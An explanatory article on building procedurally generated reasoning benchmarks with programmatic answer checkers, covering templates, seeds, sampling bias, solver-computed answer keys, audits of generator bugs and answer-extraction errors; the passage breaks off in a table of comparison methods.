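# Procedurally generated benchmarks with programmatic answer checking: building them, controlling difficulty and distribution shift, and judging the results

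## The parts of a generated benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing computer systems or tracking changes in one system. Most benchmarks are fixed, published lists of questions and answers. A procedurally generated benchmark is a program that produces problems from templates or formal structures, computes their answers, and scores submitted answers, so nobody has to write the questions or mark the replies by hand. The program's author can choose how hard the problems are and how they differ from the ones a system was trained on. Many such benchmarks test reasoning in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with problems from arithmetic, logic and planning or with puzzles such as Sudoku.

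### From template to score

A small school problem has all the parts. A *template* is a problem text or formal structure with open slots, together with rules for filling the slots and a formula or procedure for the answer. The apple-box template reads:

> *Name* packs *m* boxes with *k* apples each. The delivery truck damages *b* of the boxes, and *Name* throws away every apple in a damaged box. How many apples are left?

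The values that go into the slots are the *parameters*. Here k runs from 2 to 10, m from 5 to 20 and b from 1 to 4, and the name comes from a list of 20. Since m − b boxes survive and each holds k apples, the answer is k(m − b). These ranges guarantee that at least one box survives, because m is at least 5 and b is at most 4.

The *generator* is the program that turns the template, the parameter ranges and a seed into a problem with its answer. The *seed* is a number that fixes the program's random choices. A computer usually calculates its "random" numbers by a set procedure from a starting value, so anyone who runs the same generator with the same seed gets the same problem again. Each concrete problem is an *instance*. Two seeds might give these two:

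- Ruth packs 12 boxes with 6 apples each. The delivery truck damages 3 of the boxes, and Ruth throws away every apple in a damaged box. How many apples are left? (6 × (12 − 3) = 54)
- Tomasz packs 5 boxes with 10 apples each. The delivery truck damages 4 of the boxes, and Tomasz throws away every apple in a damaged box. How many apples are left? (10 × (5 − 4) = 10)

There are 9 possible values of k, 16 of m and 4 of b, so the template has 9 × 16 × 4 = 576 numerical variants. With 20 names it yields 11,520 different texts, but that count overstates the variety because changing the name doesn't change the arithmetic. For a system that can ignore names, the template contains only 576 problems, few enough that they could all appear in training.

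The *answer key* for Ruth's problem is the number 54. The *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that decides whether a submitted answer is correct. Here it only has to compare two numbers. When a problem has many correct answers, the key is a set of conditions. For example, the Sudoku checker in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the submitted grid obeys the rules and fits the puzzle, and it needs no stored solution.

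The same paper defines a "verifiable environment" as a triple E = (I, P, R), where I is the template, P the generator and R the checker. Drawing parameters p from P gives one concrete problem, E<sub>p</sub> = (I<sub>p</sub>, R<sub>p</sub>), where I<sub>p</sub> is the filled-in text and R<sub>p</sub> is the checker for that text, which assigns a number R<sub>p</sub>(o) to any output o. For Ruth's problem, p is (Ruth, k = 6, m = 12, b = 3), and R<sub>p</sub>(o) is 1 if o is 54 and 0 otherwise.

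Hugging Face's *Reasoning Gym Environment* documents how to run Reasoning Gym, a public library of generators, through OpenEnv, a framework for connecting models to tasks. The whole process takes a few lines of code. The user's code specifies a task ("leg_counting"), a seed (42) and a number of questions (10). It receives a question about how many legs a cat has, submits "4", and gets back a score of 1.0 and the correct answer. Changing the seed to 99 produces a new set of questions. A wrong answer usually scores 0, but some tasks give partial credit, so an average score is not always the share of problems solved.

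Another part, the *split*, divides the instances into those a system may train on and those used to test it. A random split of the apple problems puts some combinations of k, m and b on each side. A different split could train on m from 5 to 12 and test on m from 13 to 20, with 288 numerical variants on each side, so that every test problem has more boxes than any training problem. Both splits use the same template and formula. To succeed on the random split, a system only has to handle new combinations of familiar numbers. The second split also requires it to apply the method to numbers of boxes it never saw in training.

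### Origins

Much of the current design was already present in bAbI, a set of 20 toy reading tasks from Facebook that Weston, Bordes and colleagues presented in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). A simulation moved characters and objects between rooms, described the events in short sentences, and generated questions about the result. If John is in the playground and picks up the football, the football is in the playground, and the program has the correct answer because it tracks the football's location. Each task isolates one skill, such as counting, negation or chaining two facts. Weston and colleagues took this idea from software testing, where each small test examines one piece of behaviour.

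Results on SCAN depended heavily on how the commands were split between training and testing. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote a small grammar that produces 20,910 commands, such as "jump left" or "walk twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent neural networks, the usual design for language at the time, on different portions of these commands. After training on a random 80%, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands at least 24, the best network got 20.8% right. When training showed "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in every combination, the best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the networks had learned the grammar.

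*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to school mathematics, from arithmetic and algebra to probability, in the DeepMind Mathematics Dataset. One group of tests uses the same types of question as the training set, and another uses larger numbers, more terms or longer compositions. The best model in the paper, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models), averaged 76% on the first group and 50% on the second.

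### Reasons for generating tests, and the price

Saxton and colleagues chose to generate questions rather than collect them from people. People would have contributed more varied problems and wording, but their questions are hard to collect and validate at the scale required. A generator can produce as many questions as needed, with better guarantees that the answers are correct, and it lets researchers control each source of difficulty separately.

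Fresh problems have become more valuable since then. Published questions end up in the text that models train on, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. One reason *TRON* (2026), which generates visual reasoning problems, gives for abandoning fixed collections is that newer models have often already seen large parts of them. With a generator, the benchmark's author can create new problems on the day of the test.

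The program can produce exact answers because it has an advantage over the system it tests. Zeng and colleagues point out that their programs may run a sorting routine while the model has to sort the list by reasoning, and that checking a solution is sometimes far easier than finding one. SCAN was informative because Lake and Baroni could control the variation, withholding one verb's combinations and leaving everything else in place. With the apple boxes, a tester could keep k and b fixed, raise m, and see where errors begin.

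The drawback is that the problems are narrow and artificial. bAbI had a vocabulary of about 150 words, and a typical task used four characters, three objects and six locations. By December 2016, *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reported a model that solved all 20 tasks, meaning its error was at most 5% on each. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation with adjustable settings and mixed skills that the original tasks had kept apart, such as following an object and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models with over 99% accuracy on the original tasks lost 30 to 50% on the mixtures if they had first been trained on general text, and 50 to 80% if they had been designed for bAbI without such training. This difference between the two groups had not been visible in the original scores.

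That is a serious flaw in bAbI, but it doesn't show that generated problems in general are flawed. The new mixtures used the same small world of rooms and footballs, yet they ranked models in much the same order as SQuAD, a widely used reading test with questions written by people. The original bAbI had ranked them quite differently. So the problem was largely that the original scripts had used so little of that world.

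The wording of generated questions can be just as narrow. One of Saxton and colleagues' trained models correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when they removed the full stop. Their Transformer got 14 of 40 questions right from real British exams for 16-year-olds, about an E grade. They had not expected it to do well, because the generated questions varied so little in phrasing.

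The low scores that neural networks got on SCAN in 2017 were a poor guide to what later models could do. Those networks had learned everything they knew from SCAN, and the best of them reached 20.8% on the split by length. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a large language model a small set of worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones first. It reached 99.7% on the same split without any further training. The comparison is a little generous to the language model, because the researchers chose 14 of the examples to cover the meaning of all SCAN's commands.

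The other drawback is that one mistake in a generator can spoil every question it produces, rather than a single question as in a hand-written test. Suppose someone writing the apple-box generator types km − b instead of k(m − b), subtracting the number of boxes rather than the number of apples in them. The key for Ruth's problem becomes 69. The two formulas agree only when k is 1, and k starts at 2, so the key is wrong for all 576 numerical variants and a system that reasons correctly scores zero. Errors in the wording spread in the same way. If the template left out the sentence about throwing apples away, a careful reader could reasonably answer km and would be marked wrong every time.

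Errors that large show up quickly, but subtler ones may not. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) checked its generated problems with theorem provers, planning programs and algebra systems, and added human review and code audits. It still warns users that the generators may contain bugs and that a problem's text may not always match its formal version.

### The same generators as training ground

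Since 2024 generators have also been used to train models, which changes what a test score can mean. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number, called a reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For language models, the reward commonly came from a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, replaced that second model with a checker and named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The language model writes answers to a problem, the checker gives each correct answer a fixed reward and every other answer 0, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely.

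RLVR needs a large stock of problems and a program that can check the answers. A generated benchmark provides both, and OpenEnv uses the score as the reward. Adjustable difficulty also helps. If a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, the algorithm can't learn from comparing them, so Zeng and colleagues discard such problems during training. Their system also makes a task harder once the model gets 90% right at the current top level. *Frontier Learning* (2026) likewise uses generators to keep producing problems at the limit of the model's ability. Errors in the benchmark carry over into training, so a model trained against the faulty apple key would be rewarded for answering 69.

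Libraries now package generators for both purposes. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with checkers, and *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues) translates the templates for 94 of the tasks, so that the problems now come in 14 languages. Lacombe and colleagues put making each task broad ahead of having many tasks. Their generator also generates the rules of the planning world, whereas Reasoning Gym offers particular planning puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

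Large developers train on collections of this kind. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLVR on 21 environments at once, including puzzles, mathematics and code. NVIDIA published the NeMo Gym software with that model, and its *Release Notes* list training environments and a connection to Reasoning Gym. A later version added well-known benchmarks. A recent model may therefore have trained on the public generator used to test it. Even when a new seed provides a freshly drawn instance, the model may have trained on many problems of the same type.

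Researchers who train the model themselves can choose how similar the test is to the training data. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) draws 1,200 training puzzles and 96 test puzzles per difficulty level from the same Reasoning Gym generators, so its scores measure performance on new instances of puzzle types seen in training. To test performance on unseen types, Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their 400 generators out of training for their controlled experiments and drew 50 problems from each of those 50, for a test of 2,500 problems.

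## Writing the generator and its answer key

Nobody reads most of the instances that a generator produces, so their quality depends on how the program builds them. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges computer-written mathematics problems by three standards. The problem must be *well-defined*, which means it gives the reader all the necessary information and has one reasonable reading. It must be *feasible*, which means it has a solution that makes sense in the situation it describes. Its answer key must also be correct.

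The apple-box template is not well-defined without the sentence about throwing apples away, and its answer key is wrong if it uses the formula km − b. The template would not be feasible if the ranges allowed 4 damaged boxes out of 3, because a negative number of apples would be left.

### Turning an existing problem into a template

The easiest starting point is a question that somebody has already written and solved. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from the test set of GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates and drew 50 instances from each, 5,000 in all. The annotator marks the parts of a template that can vary, such as numbers, people's names, foods and currencies, and gives each one a *domain*, a range or list of permitted values. The annotator then adds conditions that the values must meet together. A common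 condition is that one number divides another, because the answer to a grade-school question should be a whole number.

Programs then check the annotation against the original question. They confirm that none of the original values remain in the template, that the original values satisfy all the conditions, and that those values produce the original answer. In Ruth's problem, there are 12 boxes of 6 apples, 3 boxes are damaged, and the answer is 54. If an annotator writes km − b, the result is 69, so the last check fails. If an annotator writes k(m − 3), leaving in the original 3, the result is 54 and the last check passes, but the key is wrong whenever b is not 3, which is the case for 432 of the 576 numerical variants. The search for leftover values is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

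People also reviewed 10 random samples from each template. If a fault affects a share p of the instances, the chance that at least one of ten samples contains it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. For the leftover 3, p is 0.75, so the reviewers are almost certain to see a faulty instance. The chance is 40% for a fault that affects 5% of instances and just under 10% for one that affects 1%. A 95% chance of seeing a 1% fault requires 299 samples. Ten samples are therefore enough to find a broken template, but they will usually miss a fault that occurs only with a rare combination of values.

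After testing their models, Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed again by hand any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This check covers every question, though a wrong key can still pass if two models make the same mistake as the annotator.

A template also inherits the faults of its original question and answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for invalid questions in existing benchmarks, describes questions about depreciation or percentage growth whose answers were wrongly calculated as if "constant rate" meant the same amount each year. A template built from such a question would pass the comparison with the original answer, since both contain the same error.

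Writing 100 templates by hand is feasible, but writing thousands is slow, so some researchers have a language model write them. In VarBench, a system from 2024, the model picks out the numbers in a question and writes a function that computes the answer from them. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting keys were correct for 95.1% of instances based on GSM8K and 87.4% of those based on MATH, a harder set that ranges from high-school exercises to olympiad problems. A system that solved every MATH variant would therefore score only about 87%.

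### Starting from a formal structure

A template made from an existing question always has the same solution steps. A generator can instead create the structure of the problem itself, such as a set of logical statements, the rules of a planning world or a grammar, and then render it as text. The number of steps and how they fit together can then vary between instances.

Reasoning Core generates its logic problems with a grammar that produces the English and the logic at the same time. Each rule pairs an English phrase with the matching piece of logic. For example, a rule might pair "everyone who is *A* is *B*" with the formula ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), and filling in "tall" and "kind" changes both. The English and the logic can then disagree only if a rule is wrong, and a person can read the rules because there are far fewer of them than instances.

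A generator that chooses grammar rules at random and must reach a minimum depth tends to produce deep but narrow problems, which Lacombe and colleagues call "spikes". The expression ((((2 + 3) × 4) − 1) × 5) is a spike of depth 4 with five numbers, and each step after the first needs only the previous result and one new number. A full binary tree of the same depth combines 16 numbers, and evaluating it requires keeping several partial results at once. If nearly all depth-4 problems are spikes, the benchmark covers only a small part of what that setting suggests. Reasoning Core therefore has a *bushiness* setting that makes the generator widen the tree as well as deepen it.

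### Drawing valid instances

Most random combinations of values don't make a valid problem. A small change to the apple-box template shows why:

> *Name* packs *N* apples into *m* boxes, with the same number in each. The delivery truck damages *b* of the boxes, and *Name* throws away every apple in a damaged box. How many apples are left?

The answer is now (N/m)(m − b). If the generator draws N and m independently, it may put 100 apples into 7 boxes, which leaves 14.29 apples in each. To avoid this, the generator first draws m and the hidden quantity k, the number of apples per box, and then prints N = km, which is always divisible by m. This is *solution-first sampling*, in which the generator chooses the solution, or part of it, and builds the question around it.

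The other method, *rejection sampling*, draws all the values freely and throws away the invalid combinations. It's simple to write, and it works even when the author can't see how to construct valid instances directly. But it changes the mix of instances. Suppose N runs from 10 to 200 and m from 5 to 20, with every value equally likely. Of the 3,056 possible pairs, only the 293 in which m divides N survive. A small number of boxes divides more totals than a large one does, so problems with few boxes survive more often:

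| Number of boxes | Totals that divide evenly | Share before rejection | Share after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 15 | 13 | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 6.3% | 3.4% |

Ziat and Pépin (2026) prove the general rule in *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator*. Let P be the distribution from which the program draws its candidates, A the set of valid instances, and B some part of A. Rejection sampling then returns a member of B with probability P(B)/P(A). Here A has probability 293/3,056 and the valid five-box problems have probability 39/3,056, so an accepted instance has five boxes with probability 39/293, or 13.3%. If all candidates are equally likely, rejection keeps all valid instances equally likely but shifts the distribution of their features, such as the number of boxes. An average score over these instances gives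 five-box problems almost four times the weight of twenty-box problems, although the program draws candidates of both sizes equally often.

The shift disappears if the author also requires between 2 and 10 apples per box, because exactly nine totals then remain for each number of boxes and the shares are equal again. This gives the same distribution as drawing k and m directly, but the program has to try about 21 candidates for each one it keeps. The average number of tries is always 1/P(A), which can be very large. Ziat and Pépin give the example of two whole numbers between 0 and 1,000 that must add up to 1,000. Only 1,001 of the 1,002,001 pairs qualify, so the program needs about 1,000 tries, while drawing the first number and subtracting it from 1,000 takes only one.

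When no such trick is available, a constraint solver can help, but repeatedly asking it for solutions gives little assurance about their distribution, since it returns whichever solution its search reaches first. Ziat and Pépin instead use the solver to divide the space of candidates into non-overlapping regions that together contain every solution. Their program picks a region with probability proportional to its size, draws a candidate inside it, and rejects it if it is invalid. This keeps all solutions equally likely and wastes fewer tries.

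Solution-first sampling can also distort the mix of problems. Suppose the task is to pack N apples into 5 to 20 equal boxes of 2 to 10 apples each. There are five ways to pack 60 apples and one way to pack 10. A generator that first draws the number of boxes and the number of apples per box, then prints only their product, will therefore produce the 60-apple problem five times as often as the 10-apple one. Problems with many solutions come up more often, and may well be easier.

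The hidden solution can also leave traces in the problem. In a *satisfiability* problem, the solver has to set true-or-false variables so that every clause, such as "A or not B or C", is true. A generator can choose the settings first and keep only the clauses that those settings make true. There are eight ways to place "not" in a clause with three given variables, and the hidden settings rule out one of them. In the remaining seven, each variable appears four times in the form that is true under the hidden settings and three times in the form that is false. With enough clauses, a solver can guess a variable's setting by counting whether it appears more often with or without "not".

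*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a solver for random formulas of this type that estimates the hidden settings from such statistical evidence and then repairs the guess. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) hides several solutions in one formula and shifts them all by the same random pattern, because otherwise a solver could try a known list of solutions. It's unclear how far language models pick up traces like these when they reason in words, but a model that can write and run code could count clauses.

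A programming mistake can produce a puzzle that its stored solution doesn't solve. In Futoshiki, the player fills a grid with numbers so that no number repeats in a row or column and the printed "greater than" and "less than" signs hold. The Futoshiki generator in SynLogic, a public collection of logic tasks, draws a valid grid and then prints signs at random without looking at the numbers. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) discovered this in the audit for a later paper, also called *Reasoning Core*. Each sign has an even chance of contradicting the stored grid, so with the default four signs, only one stored solution in 16 obeys all of them. A generator for the board game Go in Reasoning Gym plants a capturing move, adds a random stone as a decoy, and then checks only that the move is still legal, so the move may no longer capture anything. If a generator changes the puzzle after choosing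 the solution, it has to test the solution again at the end.

Sometimes an author deliberately skews the mix of answers. Reasoning Core caps how often any one answer may appear in a batch. Without a cap, if 90% of a generator's true-or-false questions came out true, a model that always answered "true" would score highly.

### Computing the answer

For the apple boxes, a formula gives the answer key. When the answer depends on a sequence of events, it's usually easier to simulate them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether a model that can call software tools follows a prescribed procedure, such as fetching a list and treating its even and odd items differently. The tools perform fixed whole-number operations, but names like "tool_a" don't reveal which ones, so the model has to call the tools to get the results. For each template, difficulty level and seed, a Python function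 carries out the procedure and records the correct sequence of calls and the final number.

Other questions need a solver because generating them doesn't produce the answer. Reasoning Core generates sets of random statements, and the task is to decide whether they imply a further statement, contradict it or leave it open. It uses the theorem prover Vampire to find the answer. If Vampire derives the further statement from the others, the key is "entailment", and if it derives the negation, the key is "contradiction". Reasoning Core also uses the planner FastDownward for planning problems and the algebra system SymPy for equations.

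The generator should label a problem "neutral" only if the prover has shown that neither the statement nor its negation follows from the premises. If the prover runs out of time, the answer is unknown and the generator should discard the problem. Lacombe and colleagues give their solvers more time at higher difficulty levels, which reduces timeouts on the hardest problems. Discarding slow problems is another form of rejection, and it removes problems that are hard for the solver, which may or may not be hard for the model being tested.

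The method that computes the key has to be strong enough to answer the question correctly. SynLogic's Minesweeper task asks for every hidden cell that must contain a mine. Sileo and colleagues found that its key comes from one rule: if a revealed number needs as many further mines as it has unknown neighbours, all those neighbours are mines. A player who combines two numbers can often correctly deduce mines that the key omits. Similarly, the validity test in a Reasoning Gym syllogism task leaves out one of the classical rules, so it labels some invalid arguments as valid.

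### Testing for solutions

Solution-first sampling guarantees that a problem has a solution, provided that the stored solution fits the finished problem. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) used it for many of the harder puzzles in a set of 128 logic-programming problems and found it more reliable than generating constraints freely, which can require a long search to find out whether a solution exists. In optimisation problems, however, there may be a better solution than the stored one, so the benchmark's author still has to find the optimum. Szeider's checkers compare each answer with that optimum.

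When a generator samples parameters freely, a solver has to determine whether each problem has a solution. *MathConstraint* (2026) draws the parameters of combinatorial problems, translates each problem for a solver and stores the solver's result. It keeps problems that the solver proves impossible, for which the correct answer is that no solution exists. Such problems are fair if the instructions allow that answer. Otherwise, the model loses points for not solving an unsolvable problem, as happened with some river-crossing puzzles in a 2025 test of reasoning models. MathConstraint's generator doesn't balance solvable and impossible problems, so the proportion of each depends on the parameter ranges.

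A puzzle can have correct solutions other than the one the generator stored. *Reasoning* (2025) generates puzzles by drawing a string of bits and a string of operations, running the operations, and revealing the intermediate result at a few points. The solver has to find operations that produce those intermediate results and the same final value. The original operations are one solution, but exponentially many others may exist. A checker that compared answers with the stored string would reject all the others, even though they are correct.

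A program can check whether a puzzle has a unique solution by searching until it either finds a second one or runs out of possibilities. *BeyondBench* (2025) does this for grid puzzles with a *backtracking* search. The program puts a permitted number in the next empty cell, moves on to the following cell, and goes back to try another number when it gets stuck. It counts the completed grids and stops when the count reaches two. Take a 2 × 2 grid in which each row and column must contain a 1 and a 2. The empty grid has two solutions, so the program would report that it is ambiguous. With any one cell filled in, only one solution remains. A general constraint solver can do the same check by finding one solution, then running again with an added constraint that forbids it.

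Some generators guarantee a single answer by construction, so they don't need to test for one. One early Reasoning Core task asks for the only cycle in a network. The generator starts with a simple path, which has no cycle, and adds one link, which creates exactly one. Other tasks filter out problems that don't have a single answer. A later version of the collection, with 50 generators, keeps a game position only if complete analysis finds a single best move, and an unfinished mathematical proof only if exactly one of the candidate lines completes it.

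An author can also keep problems with several solutions and either add a rule that selects one, such as the shortest plan or the first in alphabetical order, or have the checker accept any valid answer. Storing one of several valid answers and marking the rest wrong is a mistake. Sileo and colleagues found six Reasoning Gym tasks that do this. In one, the model must decode a message in which every letter has moved the same unknown number of places through the alphabet. All 26 shifts fit the coded text, and the model can identify the expected answer only by assuming that the message is in English, which the task doesn't state.

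### What the evaluator keeps back

A hidden solution is no longer useful once it is exposed, and anyone who has the generator and the seed can recompute it. The seed of a test instance therefore needs the same protection as its answer key.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Merlin-Bench, a benchmark that asks AI agents to prove their answers to a checking program. The evaluator also withholds a method. Many of the benchmark's problems are hard in general but easy if they have some special structure. Satisfiability, for example, becomes easy when every clause contains only two variables. The generator produces instances with such a structure, and the evaluator solves them with a reference algorithm that exploits it. The agent is told neither the structure nor the algorithm, so it has to notice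 the structure or find another way to solve the problem.

Before release, Shu and colleagues confirm that the checker accepts the reference solution and rejects some invalid proofs. They also give the structure and the reference solution to a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and keep the case only if the model can complete the proof within the time limit (600 seconds in their experiments). This shows that the instructions, software and time limit are adequate, but not that a system could succeed without that help.

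### ArgGYM and its second engine

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these steps, and the paper also reports tests of the program that supplies the answer keys. The benchmark covers *defeasible* reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger objection defeats it. For example, if Tweety is a bird and birds normally fly, one may conclude that Tweety flies, but learning that Tweety is a penguin overturns that conclusion. Each instance contains a formal theory with facts, rules, conflicts and preferences between arguments. A program called an argumentation engine works out which claims are justified, overruled or undecided.

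The generator builds each candidate from the task, the level, the rules for comparing arguments and the seed. Structural tests check that the candidate contains the pattern the task is about. For instance, a question about the status of several claims must include at least one justified, one overruled and one undecided claim. The engine computes the outcome, and the program rejects any candidate that fails either the structural tests or the engine's. The 12 tasks, 15 levels and 4 ways of comparing arguments make 720 combinations. For each combination, the program tries seeds until it has two accepted instances, for a total of 1,440, and it records the accepted seeds and the rejection statistics. Deveci and colleagues fixed the engine, PyArg, at version 2.0.2 because an update could change which candidates are accepted.

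They then rescored all 1,440 stored reference answers, and every one received full marks. That rules out errors in saving, loading and scoring the instances, but a bug in PyArg would affect both the key and the repeat run. So they also evaluated the theories with Arg2P, an engine from a different team. In 11,400 theory evaluations, including some of theories changed by an update or a reference solution, the two engines agreed on the status of every claim under the benchmark's standard rules. The engines also agreed on all 600 answers in the task that uses other rules.

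The comparison showed one difference. PyArg treats two rules with the same content as one rule even if their names differ, while Arg2P keeps them separate. This changed intermediate steps in 380 theories but didn't change any key. It could still affect scoring, because a model's answer may add a duplicate rule. Deveci and colleagues screened 17,640 archived answers for this risk and rescored the 625 in doubt. Three verdicts changed, all from wrong to right, and no model's overall score moved by more than 0.1 percentage points.

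This comparison is strong evidence that the answer keys are correct, because a bug would go undetected only if two teams had made the same mistake. It doesn't test the wording of the tasks, because both engines take the formal theory as input rather than the text shown to the model. This matters little in ArgGYM, where nearly all tasks show the model the formal theory itself.

The second method has to be independent of the first. Sileo and colleagues found a case in Reasoning Gym where it wasn't. The checker for an integration task differentiates the key and compares the result with the original function. One branch of the program accidentally defines "sin" and "cos" as unknown functions, so SymPy may be unable to work out the integral and return it unsolved. Differentiating an unsolved integral gives back the original function, so the key passes the check even though it contains no answer.

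### When the text and the key disagree

Most benchmarks present their problems in words, and then a correct computation can still produce a wrong key, because it answers a different question from the one in the text. Using strict criteria, Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in the default settings of 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. Several were mismatches of this kind:

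| Task | What the text conveys | What the key assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Working days between two dates | Both dates are in the same year | The second date may be in the following year |
| Powers of negative numbers | −2², which by convention is −4 | (−2)², which is 4 |
| Rectangles in a drawing | Count all the rectangles | Count only those the program drew, not those formed where they overlap |
| Missing angle of a polygon | The polygon is convex, so every angle is below 180° | The missing angle may be above 180° |
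| Chains of exponents | 2 ** 3 ** 2, which by convention is 2⁹ = 512 | (2³)² = 64 |

Each computation makes sense on its own, and all of them could pass a test that checks only the answer key's code or only whether the problem has a solution.

The auditors had language models read the source code. They also had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer sampled problems at the two lowest difficulty settings, because a disagreement with the key on an easy problem is more likely to reveal a fault in the problem than a weakness of the model. A stronger model examined the disagreements, and then human reviewers did. The reviewers reproduced each confirmed fault by hand rather than accept a model's verdict as proof. The figures shouldn't be used to rank the three collections, since the auditors had already used the same procedure to correct their own tasks during development, but they show that faults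 can survive in widely used public code.

Translating text into logic is riskier than producing both from one grammar. In RePro, a language model rewrites a problem, and a second step translates it into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A model then compares the text with the Lean version three times, and the program discards the problem unless all three comparisons find a match. Finally, an automated prover must prove the answer. Zhou and colleagues say the comparison screens problems but doesn't prove that the two versions mean the same thing. They report that 100% of their keys are correct, but this follows from the design, because they keep only problems whose keys meet their definition of correct, which is having a checked proof and matching the quantity asked for.

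The filter retained 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems. The prover failed so often on harder competition mathematics that Zhou and colleagues left those problems out. As with any rejection step, the remaining problems are not a fair sample of the originals, because the filter keeps only those that this prover could handle.

A generated question can be awkward even when its answer key is correct and its text is faithful. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark of decision problems, had two AI reviewers answer 65 generated questions without seeing the key. All their answers matched the key, but they flagged two questions as possibly ambiguous and rated more than 50 as only partly natural. Ten families of questions were revised before the next version to improve wording and consistency and to remove shortcuts.

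### Tests before release

The order below puts cheap tests first, since a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

1. **Repeat a seed.** Run the generator twice with the same seed, on two machines if possible, and compare the texts and keys. Fix the versions of all solvers and libraries.
2. **Work out two cases by hand.** Use different values in every slot, so that a number left over from the first case produces a wrong answer in the second.
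3. **Run the extremes.** Try the smallest and largest value of every parameter. If the template is small, run everything: a computer can check all 576 apple-box variants in well under a second.
4. **Check the finished problem against its stored solution.** Do this after the last change to the text or the constraints, and test every rule that the text mentions.
5. **Run a solver on every instance.** Discard those on which it runs out of time and record how many there were. Where the text implies a single answer, search for a second one.
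6. **Look at what survived.** Compare the parameters and answers of the accepted instances with the distribution the author intended, and record which test rejected the others.
7. **Compute the keys in a second way.** Use a program that shares no code with the first. If no other engine exists, trying every possibility on small instances will do.
8. **Test the connection to the checker.** Every Reasoning Core generator has a function that confirms that the stored answer earns full marks, that answers to other instances don't all earn credit, and that an empty or garbled reply doesn't crash the program. Sileo and colleagues stress that passing it doesn't show that the problems make sense.
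9. **Have people and strong models answer from the text alone.** Start with the easiest settings, withhold the key, and investigate every disagreement before deciding who is right.
10. **Turn each fault into a permanent test.** Reduce it to the smallest instance that shows it, and run the whole collection of such instances again after every change to the generator.

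## Checking submitted answers and measuring the checker's errors

A language model usually answers Ruth's problem by explaining that 12 − 3 = 9 boxes survive, multiplying 9 by 6, and finishing with "So Ruth has **54 apples** left," rather than replying with just "54". The checker turns this text into a verdict, usually in three steps. *Extraction* finds the final answer in the reply, here "54 apples". *Normalisation* removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as the bold type and the unit. *Comparison* decides whether the result agrees with the answer key. A mistake at any step can produce a *false negative*, a correct answer that the checker rejects, or a *false positive*, a wrong answer that it accepts.

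### Finding the answer in the reply

Simple extraction rules fail easily. A checker that takes the first number in the reply above gets 12. One that looks for the key anywhere in the text would wrongly accept a reply that works out 54, then adds the 3 damaged boxes and concludes 57. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested a deliberately careless checker on 120 wrong replies designed to fool it, and it accepted 100 of them. It accepted 28 when Ray required a marker such as "Final answer:", and none when it also compared numbers more strictly.

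If a checker requires a marker, its author has to decide how to score replies without one. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of graders for benchmarks that combine text and images, scored the same stored replies under three rules for handling those the program couldn't parse. The choice of rule made no difference to the scores of models that kept to the format, but it changed the scores of models that rambled. An author who tests a checker only on models that follow the format won't notice the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

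Some replies mention several candidate answers without choosing one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which examines cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a model that names the correct type of software weakness while reasoning, later contradicts itself, and never gives a final answer. The grader records no answer, which is the right policy for a benchmark because a model could otherwise get credit by listing every possibility.

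Normalisation can destroy part of an answer. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five mathematics checkers before training a model. They found that one could lose the exponent in a² and another sometimes stalled. Their own procedure extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it, and compares the resulting text with the key. It runs a slower test of mathematical equivalence only if the two texts differ. They also put the key in the same box that models use for final answers in LaTeX (the standard notation for typesetting mathematics), because the parser could alter an unboxed key.

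### Choosing a comparison

The right comparison depends on what counts as a correct answer:

| Comparison | Answers it suits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the text | A name, a multiple-choice letter, a whole number in a fixed format | Rejects 0.5 when the key is 1/2 |
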